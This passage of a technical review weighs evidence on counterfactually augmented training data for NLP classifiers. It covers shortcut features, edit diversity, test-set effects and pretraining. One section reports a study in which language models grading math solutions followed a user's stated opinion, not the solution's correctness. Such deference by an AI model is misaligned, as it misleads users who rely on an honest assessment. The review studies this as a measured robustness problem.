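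The models in the experiment may have learned to ignore features that editors left alone, as the linear model predicts, or they may never have seen those features. For example, a pair that is a contradiction because the premise has two children and the hypothesis has three can't become an entailment unless somebody changes a number. Such pairs therefore fall into the quantity type and are mostly absent from training sets built on word replacements. Ordinary pairs include some of them, which is enough to give the baseline an advantage. Both explanations support collecting more varied edits, but they differ on whether partial edits harm a model that has already seen plenty of ordinary examples. The experiment with 7,000 examples suggests that such edits mostly don't.

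### The same test on yes/no questions

The BoolQ version gives weaker evidence of harm. At first, models trained only on edited questions did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He kept the training set at 9,427 examples and replaced 683 of the original questions with edits of one type. The table gives accuracy in percent, again averaged over five runs.

| Edits in the training data | Word replacement | Negation | Phrase replacement | Quantity | Insertion |
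|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Word replacements | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| Negations | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Models trained on edits beat the baseline in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both losses came from models trained on negations, which scored 2.6 points below the baseline when tested on word replacements and 2.2 points below it on phrase replacements. Models trained on word replacements even did better on phrase replacements than models trained on phrase replacements.

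These gains on unseen edit types are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on partial edits makes a model ignore all other features. The model may have kept using those features because the edits made up only 7% of its training data, so it still saw thousands of ordinary questions. The test questions also came from the same collection as the edits, so a few hundred training examples may have taught the model how those workers phrase questions, whatever type of edit they made. That would raise its scores in every column of the table without making it better at questions from other sources.

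### More edit types at a fixed size

To test transfer to another source, Joshi and He trained models on SNLI edits and tested them on MultiNLI. They started with insertions only and added one edit type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose as they added types. Training on all the edit types gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

This is the most direct support for their diagnosis, because the amount of data stayed the same and the test examples weren't edits. However, they added the edit types in only one order, starting with insertions, which transferred worst in their other experiment, so part of the rise could come from replacing bad edits with better ones rather than from variety. Starting with phrase replacements, or averaging over several orders, would have separated these possibilities.

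The advantage over ordinary pairs also disappeared as the training set grew. Joshi and He think this is because workers keep making the same kinds of edits, so a larger dataset covers few new features.

### Shortcuts that editing makes stronger

A lack of variety in the edits can also do damage by strengthening a correlation already in the data. Editors of NLI hypotheses often add negation to produce a contradiction. Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label among seed examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and that its share among such examples was even larger in the edited data.

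The premise edits should have counteracted the shortcut linking negation to contradiction, but they could balance only the negations already in the hypotheses. Whenever a worker added "not" to a hypothesis to contradict the premise, the edit created another example of that shortcut.

They then compared models trained on CAD with models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, using two challenge sets where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One is the "and false is not true" stress test, on which Huang and colleagues had also found a loss. The other consists of ordinary MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

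| Training data | Negation stress test | MultiNLI pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 57.5 (4.6) | 63.3 (3.8) |
| CAD | 49.6 (1.5) | 55.7 (4.2) |

The MultiNLI pairs are stronger evidence because people wrote those sentences in the usual way, so the oddness of an added clause can't explain the 7.6-point loss. Both gaps are only modestly larger than the variation between runs, but they agree with the earlier result from a different group.

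The other shortcut Joshi and He examined is word overlap. In NLI data, a hypothesis whose words nearly all appear in the premise tends to follow from it. Models learn this and then misclassify pairs such as "the dog chased the boy" and "the boy chased the dog". Among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, Joshi and He found a higher share of entailments in the edited data than in the seeds. This probably also comes from minimal editing, because the easiest way to make a hypothesis follow from a premise is to borrow words from it.

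The experiments didn't show that strengthening the overlap shortcut made models worse. On HANS, a challenge set built so that this shortcut fails, models trained on CAD and models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs both scored below 10% on the non-entailment pairs, so any further harm would be hard to detect. There is evidence that editing strengthens both the overlap and negation shortcuts in the data, but evidence that this harms models only for negation.

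The false alarms that Sen and colleagues found in abuse detection are a version of the same problem.

### Whether the fault lies in how people collect edits

Supporters of CAD can accept all of this and still blame the collection method. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns in the sentiment edits, including adding a qualifier so that "more and more intriguing" becomes "only slightly more intriguing". The instructions didn't ask editors to vary their edits or spread them evenly over these patterns, and people who are paid per edit tend to repeat whatever works. Joshi and He largely agree. They recommend better ways of getting varied edits, and they present their results as a limitation of existing datasets.

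Some evidence suggests that crowd workers write more varied edits when they are shown related sentences. In a small experiment for *CORE*, workers edited 200 MultiNLI examples, either unaided or with related sentences found by a search program. With the sentences, the score for how closely an edit repeats its original, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 to 0.09, and the edit distance from the original rose from 0.48 to 0.77. The experiment measured only the wording of the edits and did not test whether classifiers learn more from them.

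*CORE* trained classifiers on machine-written edits, and more varied edits seemed to work better. When GPT-3 wrote NLI edits without retrieved sentences to draw on, about 15% of them used negation, and adding them to MultiNLI lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%. With the retrieved sentences, about 7% used negation, and accuracy rose to 72.6%. The two sets of edits were the same size. The retrieved sentences also changed the edits in other ways, so the drop in negation may not have caused the gain.

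Another proposal is to change the label in only some edits. *Competency Problems* (2021) gives a proof, under strong assumptions, of when edited data is free of misleading links between single words and labels. Unless the original data was already unbiased, the only practical way to achieve this is for edits to change the label about half the time. For example, if edits reverse the labels of half the 70 negative and half the 30 positive "horror" reviews, the edited set has 50 of each, even without the original reviews.

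For negation, it would help that editors also have to make changes that keep the label. Some of those changes would add a "not", so the word would no longer appear almost only in new contradictions. The proof assumes that whether an edit flips the label is independent of which words it changes, and the paper concedes that human editors can't achieve this. It recommends checking the edited data for new shortcuts as it comes in.

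The paper also compares two sets of edits that experts made for the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. For a typical word in the BoolQ edits, 43% of its appearances were in questions whose answer had changed. Many words in the original questions were correlated with one answer, and nearly all of these correlations fell to chance level in the edited questions. In the IMDb edits, the label always changed, and the correlations between words and labels looked as strong as before. This fits the theory, but the comparison is between two different tasks, and it covers only the edited examples, whereas CAD combines them with the seeds.

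For NLI, a simpler change is to edit only the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this with a language model instead of human editors. He looked for word pairs that predict a label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always in contradictions. He then had the model rewrite the premises of examples containing these phrases so that each phrase appeared equally often with two labels. On 468 pairs of original and edited examples, a small classifier got both versions right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on SNLI fell by about a point, to 88.4%.

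The test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so the gain may not carry over to other sources. Editing only premises also doesn't address word overlap and may make it worse, because an editor who rewrites a premise so that the hypothesis follows will often borrow words from the hypothesis.

Collecting better edits has drawbacks that weaken the case for CAD. An editor who has to find an unusual way to change a label needs more time than one who adds "not", so each edit costs more. As edits depart further from their seeds, they also become more like new examples, and the pairs show less precisely what determined the label.

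The method's original appeal was that nobody had to list the shortcuts beforehand. It also loses part of that appeal if the edits must cover every robust feature, because somebody has to know which features the editors are missing. A list of grammatical edit types is only a rough guide to the missing features, since replacing a verb, a color and an occupation all count as the same type. Joshi and He's other suggestion avoids the problem by changing the training method so that the model relies less on the features that editors changed.

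## How the verdict depends on the test set

Joshi and He suggest changing the training data or the training method, but which of two classifiers scores higher can also depend on the test set. CAD does best on edited test sets, whose examples were made with the same kind of minimal edit as the training data. On ordinary text its gains are smaller, and sometimes it scores below the baseline.

### Original and edited examples

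In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues set aside 488 original reviews and an edited version of each for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent for the SVM, which weights words, and for BERT.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 seeds | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
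| CAD (seeds and edits, 3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 ordinary reviews | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 ordinary reviews | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained on CAD scored 1.4 points lower on the original reviews than the one trained on the same number of ordinary reviews, but 33 points higher on the edited reviews. An edited review keeps most of its words, including those that merely tend to occur with the old label, so a classifier that adds up word weights often predicts the old label. Training the SVM on 19,000 ordinary reviews raised its score on edited reviews to only 60.9%. BERT had less room to improve, because it already classified 86.1% of the edited reviews correctly after training on ordinary reviews.

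The same reversal occurs in NLI. The next table shows BERT's accuracy on SNLI test pairs and on 1,600 edited pairs, half with a rewritten premise and half with a rewritten hypothesis.

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | All edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD (8,300 pairs) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
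| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

The model trained on CAD scored 4.3 points lower on original pairs than a model trained on the same amount of unaugmented data, but 11.7 points higher on edited pairs. Its lead was 20 points on edited premises and only 3.5 on edited hypotheses. The same two models therefore show a large gain, a small gain or a loss from CAD, depending on the test set.

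Newer work shows a similar split between languages. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added edits written by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to the training data of a multilingual version of BERT. When the original training pairs were in English, the edits raised accuracy on English NLI test pairs by 2.2 points but lowered it by 1.8 to 5.1 points on the same test in Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Accuracy fell in these five languages even though the model trained with the edits had more data than the one trained without them.

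### A classifier that never sees the premise

Results from a classifier that reads only the hypothesis help explain why edited premises and edited hypotheses gave such different results. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on only the hypotheses from several training sets, with these accuracies in percent.

| Training data (hypotheses only) | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
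|---|---|---|---|
| CAD (8,300 pairs) | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| Always the most common label | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

The scores on edited premises are below chance because the editors paired each seed hypothesis with two new premises, one for each label it did not have originally. A classifier that can't see the premise gives the same answer both times. If that answer was right for the seed, it is wrong for both edits, and if it was wrong for the seed, it is right for exactly one of them. A classifier that gets 69.0% of the seeds right should therefore get (100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5% of the edited premises right, and the measured figure is 15.4%.

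Shortcuts are thus certain to fail on edited premises but still work fairly well on edited hypotheses. The classifier trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs classified 53.2% of the edited hypotheses correctly without seeing a premise. The editors apparently shared habits with SNLI's original writers, which would explain why ordinary training did almost as well as CAD on those pairs.

Kaushik and colleagues stress that the hypothesis-only score on original pairs falls from 69% to 44% with CAD, but that comparison changes the amount of data as well as the kind. With equal amounts of data, the score still falls substantially, from 60.2% to 44.0%, so CAD does weaken the link between a hypothesis's wording and its label.

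They attribute the remaining 9 points above guessing to the original pairs, since a classifier trained on the edits alone scored 32.4%. But training on the edits alone also teaches the shortcut in reverse, as with "horror", so some of those 9 points could come from the edited hypotheses.

A low hypothesis-only score describes the training data, not whether a model that sees both sentences will use them properly. BERT's 20-point lead on edited premises is better evidence that a model does so, because it can't do well on those pairs without using the premise. But those pairs come from the same captions and editors as the training data, and Huang and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared on MultiNLI.

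### What a high score on edited examples means

Supporters argue that a classifier's drop in accuracy from original to edited examples measures how much it relies on shortcuts, since the editor changed only what was needed to change the label. Khashabi and colleagues add that people found edited questions no harder, while a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ saw its accuracy fall by 15% on them. Even Huang and colleagues recommend adding edited examples to test sets, because benchmarks would then take longer to saturate.

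Edited tests are biased toward CAD when used to compare training sets, though, because classifiers trained on CAD have already been exposed to the editors' writing style. For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues split the reviews into training and test sets only after collecting the edits, so the edits in both sets probably came from many of the same workers. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, a Naive Bayes classifier with 69.2% and an SVM with 67.4%, though part of that accuracy would be possible even with perfect edits.

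The edits are easier to learn than the original reviews, which is a clearer sign of shared habits. An SVM trained on 1,707 edits classified 91.2% of other edits correctly, while one trained on the same number of originals classified only 80.0% of other originals correctly. The edits were easier for all five classifiers, though ELMo's difference was only 0.1 points. When workers made reviews positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", and a classifier that learns a short list like this will do well on other reviews the same people edited. Editors may also express an opinion more plainly than a reviewer with mixed feelings would. Either way, shortcuts don't explain all of the 33-point gap.

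Good scores on both original and edited reviews don't prove that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut. Suppose it needs a shortcut for 30% of reviews, and the shortcut is right 80% of the time on originals and 20% on edits. If the classifier can tell originals from edits by their style 77.3% of the time, it can follow the shortcut on reviews that look original and reverse it on reviews that look edited. It would then be right on about 66% of those reviews in both test sets, compared with 50% for guessing. Style alone probably doesn't give 77.3%, so this is an upper estimate, but Kaushik and colleagues raise the same worry. BERT might learn such a rule, though an SVM that adds up word weights can't easily do so.

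The natural remedy is to have different people write the test edits. Khashabi and colleagues argue that the expert-edited BoolQ questions avoid the patterns common in crowdsourced edits, so a gain on them can't come from memorizing those patterns. But when they compared full training sets of equal size, the model trained on the edited collection did better only on that collection's own test questions, not on the experts'. This result favors the critics, though it comes from one dataset and one pair of training runs.

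Joshi and He's results for separate edit types have a similar weakness. For each model, Joshi and He chose the version that scored best on development examples of the edit type it was trained on, which gives the model an advantage on the test set for that type.

### When the shortcut still works

Avoiding shortcuts helps on natural text only if the shortcuts fail there. Suppose a robust cue, such as an opinion word, applies to 70% of texts and is right on 90% of those, which gives 63 correct answers per 100 texts. On the other 30, a classifier either uses a shortcut or guesses. Guessing gets 15 right, for a total accuracy of 78%. The table shows what happens if the shortcut is right 80% of the time in the training source.

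| Test set | Shortcut is right | Accuracy using it | Accuracy without it | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | 80% | 87% | 78% | −9 |
| A new source | 60% | 81% | 78% | −3 |
| Another new source | 30% | 72% | 78% | +6 |
| Edited test set | 20% | 69% | 78% | +9 |

The editor reverses the label and leaves the shortcut alone, so a shortcut that was right 80% of the time is right 20% of the time on the edited test set. In data from a new source, the shortcut could be right anywhere from never to always. Whenever it is right more than half the time, a classifier that ignores it does worse than one that uses it, even though the first may be more robust by any test on edited examples. Kaushik and colleagues conceded this in 2020 with their example of audiobooks.

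In the example, dropping the shortcut lowers accuracy on original texts as much as it raises it on edited ones, but the real SVM lost only 1.4 points on original reviews and gained 33 on edited ones. The classifier in the example uses the shortcut only when the opinion words don't settle the label, whereas the SVM adds up the weights of all the words, so the shortcuts can outweigh the opinion words. Dropping the shortcuts barely lowers accuracy on original reviews, where they usually agree with the opinion words, but helps much more on edited reviews, where the two conflict.

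Besides helping a classifier guess, a shortcut can also stand in for a robust feature the model never learned about, as *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows. Suppose the correct answer is 2*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are robust features, and the shortcut *s* equals *a* + *kb* for some number *k*. The only training example has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *s* = 1 and the answer is 2.

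A model without the shortcut puts a weight of 2 on *a* and learns nothing about *b*. A model with the shortcut can make the same predictions in training with a weight of 1 on *a* and 1 on *s*. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the one that uses the shortcut (2, compared with 4 for the one that doesn't). Because *s* = *a* + *kb*, this model predicts 2*a* + *kb*. If *k* is 2, its predictions are exactly right, even though *b* never varied in training. If *k* is −2, its error on *b* is twice that of the model without the shortcut.

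They also prove that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the shortcut appears equally often with each answer. This bears on CAD, which works by balancing shortcuts in this way. But they deleted the shortcut from the input and did not train any models on edited examples. In their experiments with photos, online comments and handwritten digits, removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy, and the effect on particular groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss. Removing hair color as a shortcut also made a celebrity photo classifier more sensitive to another shortcut, whether the person wore earrings.

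Shortcuts are still risky. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the training data of six language models and reversed them in the test data. One task was to classify biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. In the training data, one gender made up 95% of one occupation and 5% of the other, and the researchers swapped these shares in the test data.

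The scores here are AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.27, compared with 0.94 after training on data with balanced genders. In another task, the models graded math solutions that came with a user's opinion of whether the solution was right, and scored 0.06, compared with 0.69. Models with no fine-tuning scored 0.11 on the math task, so they already tended to follow the user's opinion.

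These losses are large, but the test was close to the worst case for a shortcut of that strength. It belongs at the bottom of the table above, next to the edited test sets, and provides little evidence about performance on sources where the shortcut is merely weaker.

### Harmless posts that mention identity

In their 2022 study of abuse detection, Sen and colleagues left edited examples out of the test sets because earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on CAD do well on them. They tested on posts that mention gender or identity, where training on CAD usually led to more false alarms but fewer missed harmful posts. Whether the CAD-trained classifier is better therefore depends on how many of the posts are harmful.

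The table shows BERT's error rates. The classifier trained on CAD makes fewer total errors when the share of harmful posts in the test set is above the value in the last column, which is calculated from those rates.

| Task and test set | Harmless posts flagged: CAD / ordinary | Harmful posts missed: CAD / ordinary | Harmful share of test set | CAD makes fewer errors above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
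| Sexism, out-of-domain posts | 37% / 16% | 33% / 64% | 53% | 40% |
| Hate speech, out-of-domain posts | 43% / 36% | 24% / 44% | 42% | 26% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 49% / 32% | 41% / 57% | 73% | 52% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 8% / 24% | 13% / 35% | 69% | any share |

In every row, the test set has a large enough share of harmful posts for CAD to score higher. A real platform probably doesn't. If 50 of every 1,000 posts that mention gender were sexist, and the error rates stayed the same on the platform's own posts, the classifier trained on CAD would catch about 34 of the sexist posts and wrongly flag about 350 harmless ones. The one trained on ordinary data would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 150. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed post is compared with a wrongly flagged one. The macro F1 scores on these test sets all favor CAD, but they don't show which classifier would be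 better for the platform.

CAD had no such advantage on posts from the same source as the training data. Among those containing gender words, BERT trained on CAD flagged 41% of harmless posts as sexist, compared with 21% after ordinary training, and its macro F1 was lower (0.76 against 0.81).

### How much a small test set can show

Some of these differences were measured on very few examples. If a classifier's true accuracy is *p*, its measured accuracy on *n* test examples has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), roughly how far chance typically moves it. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for the 260 MultiRC questions that Khashabi and colleagues used and 2.5 for the 339 expert-edited BoolQ questions.

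Two classifiers tested on the same questions share some of that luck, so the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/*n*), or 2.8 points on MultiRC. A real difference would have to be 5 or 6 points to stand out clearly, and most of the gains and losses on MultiRC are smaller.

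Repeating the training doesn't fix this. Joshi and He report a standard deviation of only 0.2 points for one model's accuracy on quantity edits in NLI, but that measures variation between training runs. The test set has 206 examples, and sampling them adds a standard error of about 3 points. Their smallest NLI test set, for negation, has 80 examples and a standard error of about 5 points. Sen and colleagues' in-domain hate speech test on posts with identity terms has only 40 harmless posts, so the 10% that BERT flagged after training on CAD is four posts.

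Sampling error is too small to explain the leads on edited test sets. CAD's 11.7-point lead on edited NLI pairs would exceed it even if the four edits of each seed counted as a single example, leaving 400 examples. Huang and colleagues' tie on MultiNLI is also precisely measured, since 20,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.3 points. Sampling error is a greater concern for the natural question-answering sets and the separate edit types, where much of the argument rests on differences of a few points.

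Independent editors would not need very long to write larger test sets. Huang and colleagues report that the experts who wrote the contrast sets took 1 to 3 minutes per example on most datasets. At that rate, 2,000 expert-edited questions would take 33 to 100 hours and would reduce the standard error of a difference to about 1 point.

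## How the verdict depends on pretraining and the amount of data

The studies that disagree about CAD also trained different models on different amounts of data. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues saw their largest gains with classifiers that had no pretraining and were trained on 3,400 reviews. Huang and colleagues saw no gains with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 pairs. A model may learn from pretraining most of what the edits are meant to teach, and may learn the rest from a larger set of ordinary examples.

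### What pretraining adds

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on two large datasets and tested them on a challenge set for each. For MultiNLI, which has 393,000 pairs, the challenge set was HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut fails. The other dataset was question pairs from the website Quora, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, has pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

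| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

On HANS, where guessing scores about 50%, accuracy rose with model size and the amount of pretraining text. The improvement came from a small number of training pairs. MultiNLI has 727 in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but did not "enable *extrapolation*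 to unseen patterns".

PAWS is the exception, as no pretrained model learned much from the 247 PAWS-like pairs in the Quora data. Even when Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy climbed slowly to around 90%, whereas a few HANS examples were enough for 100%. PAWS sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar, so a few hundred counterexamples may not be enough.

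CAD edits create counterexamples to shortcuts, so they add little if the ordinary data already has enough for a pretrained model. SNLI has plenty for some shortcuts, since about a third of its pairs go against what the wording of the hypothesis suggests. Counterexamples to word overlap are much rarer. At MultiNLI's rate of one in 540, a sample of 8,300 pairs would contain about 15. But NLI edits strengthen the overlap shortcut instead of countering it, so most of the counterexamples they add are for the shortcuts where a pretrained model needs them least.

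Tu and colleagues also found two easier ways to get more out of the counterexamples. One is to train for longer. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, so a team that stops training when in-domain accuracy levels off will underestimate how much robustness its ordinary data can provide. The other is to train on related datasets at the same time, which raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. RoBERTa-base gained 9 points on PAWS but did not improve on HANS.

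### BERT against RoBERTa

If pretraining provides the same benefit as counterfactual edits, CAD should help RoBERTa less than BERT. Joshi and He tested this by fine-tuning both models on edited SNLI pairs and on ordinary ones, then measuring accuracy on MultiNLI. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 59.7 (0.3) | 73.8 (1.2) |
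| CAD | 60.2 (1.0) | 70.0 (1.1) |

BERT's half-point gain from CAD is smaller than the variation between runs, so CAD and ordinary data were tied for BERT, although Joshi and He describe the results as a benefit that disappears with a better model. RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points with CAD is about five times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of data, since replacing BERT with RoBERTa added 14 points with ordinary pairs and 10 with CAD.

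Two models and one test set are too few to establish a trend. BERT and RoBERTa differ in how long they were pretrained as well as in the amount of text, and any two models will differ in how much they gain from edits. MultiNLI also has many of the same shortcuts as SNLI, so RoBERTa may have lost accuracy only because it was better at using shortcuts that still worked. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Joshi and He found that CAD also did worse on the MultiNLI pairs where the negation shortcut fails. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require training copies of a single model on increasing amounts of text and repeating the comparison on several sources.

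### The crossover at about 2,000 examples

Joshi and He also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, training on CAD gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Beyond that, accuracy with CAD leveled off and ordinary pairs did better. Joshi and He attributed this to the repetitive edits in CAD.

This removes an apparent contradiction with Huang and colleagues' results. Joshi and He found a gain from using all the edit types with 1,400 examples, below the crossover, while Huang and colleagues found no gain with 8,300, well above it. The two groups still differ slightly at the larger size, where Huang and colleagues found a tie and Joshi and He found that ordinary pairs did better, but neither found a gain.

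Those two experiments differed in the share of edits as well as the amount of data. The 1,400 examples were 700 seeds with one edit each, so half were edits. The full NLI set has 1,666 seeds with four edits each, so 80% are edits. Sen and colleagues found that classifiers did best with equal numbers of seeds and edits and got worse as the share of edits grew. The larger share of edits could therefore explain some of the decline that Joshi and He attribute to size.

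A geometric argument also suggests that counterfactual edits help in small samples. With only a few examples, many different boundaries between the labels fit equally well. A seed and its edit lie close together on opposite sides of the true boundary, so a classifier that labels both correctly must place its boundary between them. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) makes this argument for training a small model to imitate a larger one. As ordinary examples accumulate, they narrow down the boundary by themselves, and the edits matter less.

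The question-answering results are worse for CAD. Joshi and He trained on increasingly large samples of the edited BoolQ questions and tested on MultiRC, using F1 because MultiRC's answers are unbalanced. With about 1,000 questions, CAD and ordinary data performed comparably. Adding more edited questions lowered the F1 score. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few kinds of edits in the dataset.

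Khashabi and colleagues' own figures show the same trend, from a tie at 1,500 questions to a 6-point loss on MultiRC with their full edited collection. This agreement is limited confirmation because both groups used the same edited questions and small samples of MultiRC.

### Where pretrained models still gain

Sentiment doesn't fit the pattern. On Kaushik and colleagues' balanced test sets, the average gain from CAD was 4.1 points for the SVM, 5.7 for Naive Bayes, 3.9 for the Bi-LSTM and 5.3 for BERT. The only pretrained model of the four, BERT, gained about as much as the others. These were single runs, but in the ten-run averages in *PairCFR*, RoBERTa also gained nearly as much as BERT, 0.6 points against 0.9. Both gains are small, and the difference between them is too slight to count as a trend.

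Pretraining did not consistently shrink the gain from counterfactual data in Sen and colleagues' experiments. Their logistic regression, which has no pretraining, gained more than BERT on sentiment and hate speech, but BERT gained twice as much on sexism. Pretraining does shrink the gain a great deal on edited test sets, where BERT had much less room to improve than the SVM.

Edits can still help when ordinary data is plentiful. In *CORE*, human edits helped DeBERTa on SST-2 even when added to the full IMDb training set. Tu and colleagues' results suggest why adding edits to plentiful ordinary data might work better than replacing that data with edits. A pretrained model can learn from a few hundred counterexamples among hundreds of thousands of examples, so a small number of edits may be enough, and the ordinary examples still supply variety.

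Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual BERT on NLI pairs in six languages, with and without machine-written edits in the same languages. In Swahili, which has the least text of the six, the edits lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.8 points, depending on which model wrote them. In English, they raised it by 1.2 to 2.4 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if less pretraining made edits more useful. But the Swahili edits were poor, and few of them changed a classifier's prediction, so their quality may explain the loss better than weak pretraining does.

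### Large language models

All of these results come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to fine-tune a model with billions of parameters on human-edited CAD and compare its out-of-domain accuracy with that of the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary examples. Kehelella and Dutta (2026) write in *COFFEQA* that using counterfactual data to fine-tune large language models "has received limited attention".

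Their own experiment comes closest, although software wrote the edits. They trained a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" at answering questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini edited each passage, for example by changing a date or a name, so that the same question had a different answer. The baseline student was trained on 16 to 256 ordinary examples. The other student was trained on half as many ordinary examples plus one edit of each, so both had the same total number of examples. They trained both students on one collection of questions and tested them on three others.

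A Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged an out-of-domain F1 of 57.8 when trained with edits and 57.1 without them. A T5 student with 220 million parameters averaged 54.5 with edits and 53.4 without. On a test where the researchers had swapped the answers in the passages, much as in the training edits, Qwen gained 4.3 points, about six times its out-of-domain gain. Older models also gained more on edited test sets.

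Even the gain of 0.7 points may overstate the benefit of the edits, because Kehelella and Dutta chose the baseline's ordinary examples from those on which the teacher was least certain, which they show are poor training data for a student. A random sample of ordinary examples might have matched or beaten the edits. The result also doesn't support the idea that edits help most when data is scarcest. With only 16 training examples, Qwen did worse with edits on all three out-of-domain sets, by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

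Other recent work uses larger models but leaves out the equal-size baseline. *Macro* fine-tuned Gemma3-12B on two topic-classification tasks in seven languages. Adding the best machine-written edits raised average in-domain accuracy from 92.5% to 93.1% on one task and from 76.9% to 77.2% on the other. The edits also enlarged the training set, so these small gains don't show that edits help more than the same amount of ordinary text would.

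*iFlip*, which uses BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, tests human edits. The edits raised accuracy on IMDb from 77.9% to 92.7%. But Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 87.4% after training on 1,707 unedited reviews, so *iFlip*'s baseline was weak and almost any extra data would probably have helped. On SNLI, edited hypotheses raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, while edited premises raised it only to 42.3%.

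### Prompting instead of training

Many people who would once have trained a classifier now prompt a large language model for the label. This avoids the problem CAD was designed to solve, since a model that never trains on IMDb can't learn IMDb's shortcuts. On Matton and colleagues' biography task, six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.76 with prompting alone, compared with 0.27 after fine-tuning on the skewed data. Training on balanced data was still better than prompting, with an average of 0.94.

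Prompting doesn't remove the shortcuts a model learned before it was given the task. On the math-grading task, the same models followed the user's opinion even without fine-tuning. A user who only prompts a model has no training data to edit, but editing the test question can help. Matton and colleagues made a copy of each question for every possible opinion (correct, incorrect or unsure) and averaged the model's answers, which raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 0.61. This requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, as with Feder and colleagues' medical notes.

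Fine-tuning still helps on tasks where prompting does badly, and whether edits also help there remains an open question. In *Macro*, Gemma3-12B scored 87.8% on one task with prompting, and fine-tuning added less than 5 points. On the other task, sorting Bible verses by theme, it scored 49.0% with prompting, and fine-tuning added 28 points. Adding the edits raised scores by less than one more point on either task.

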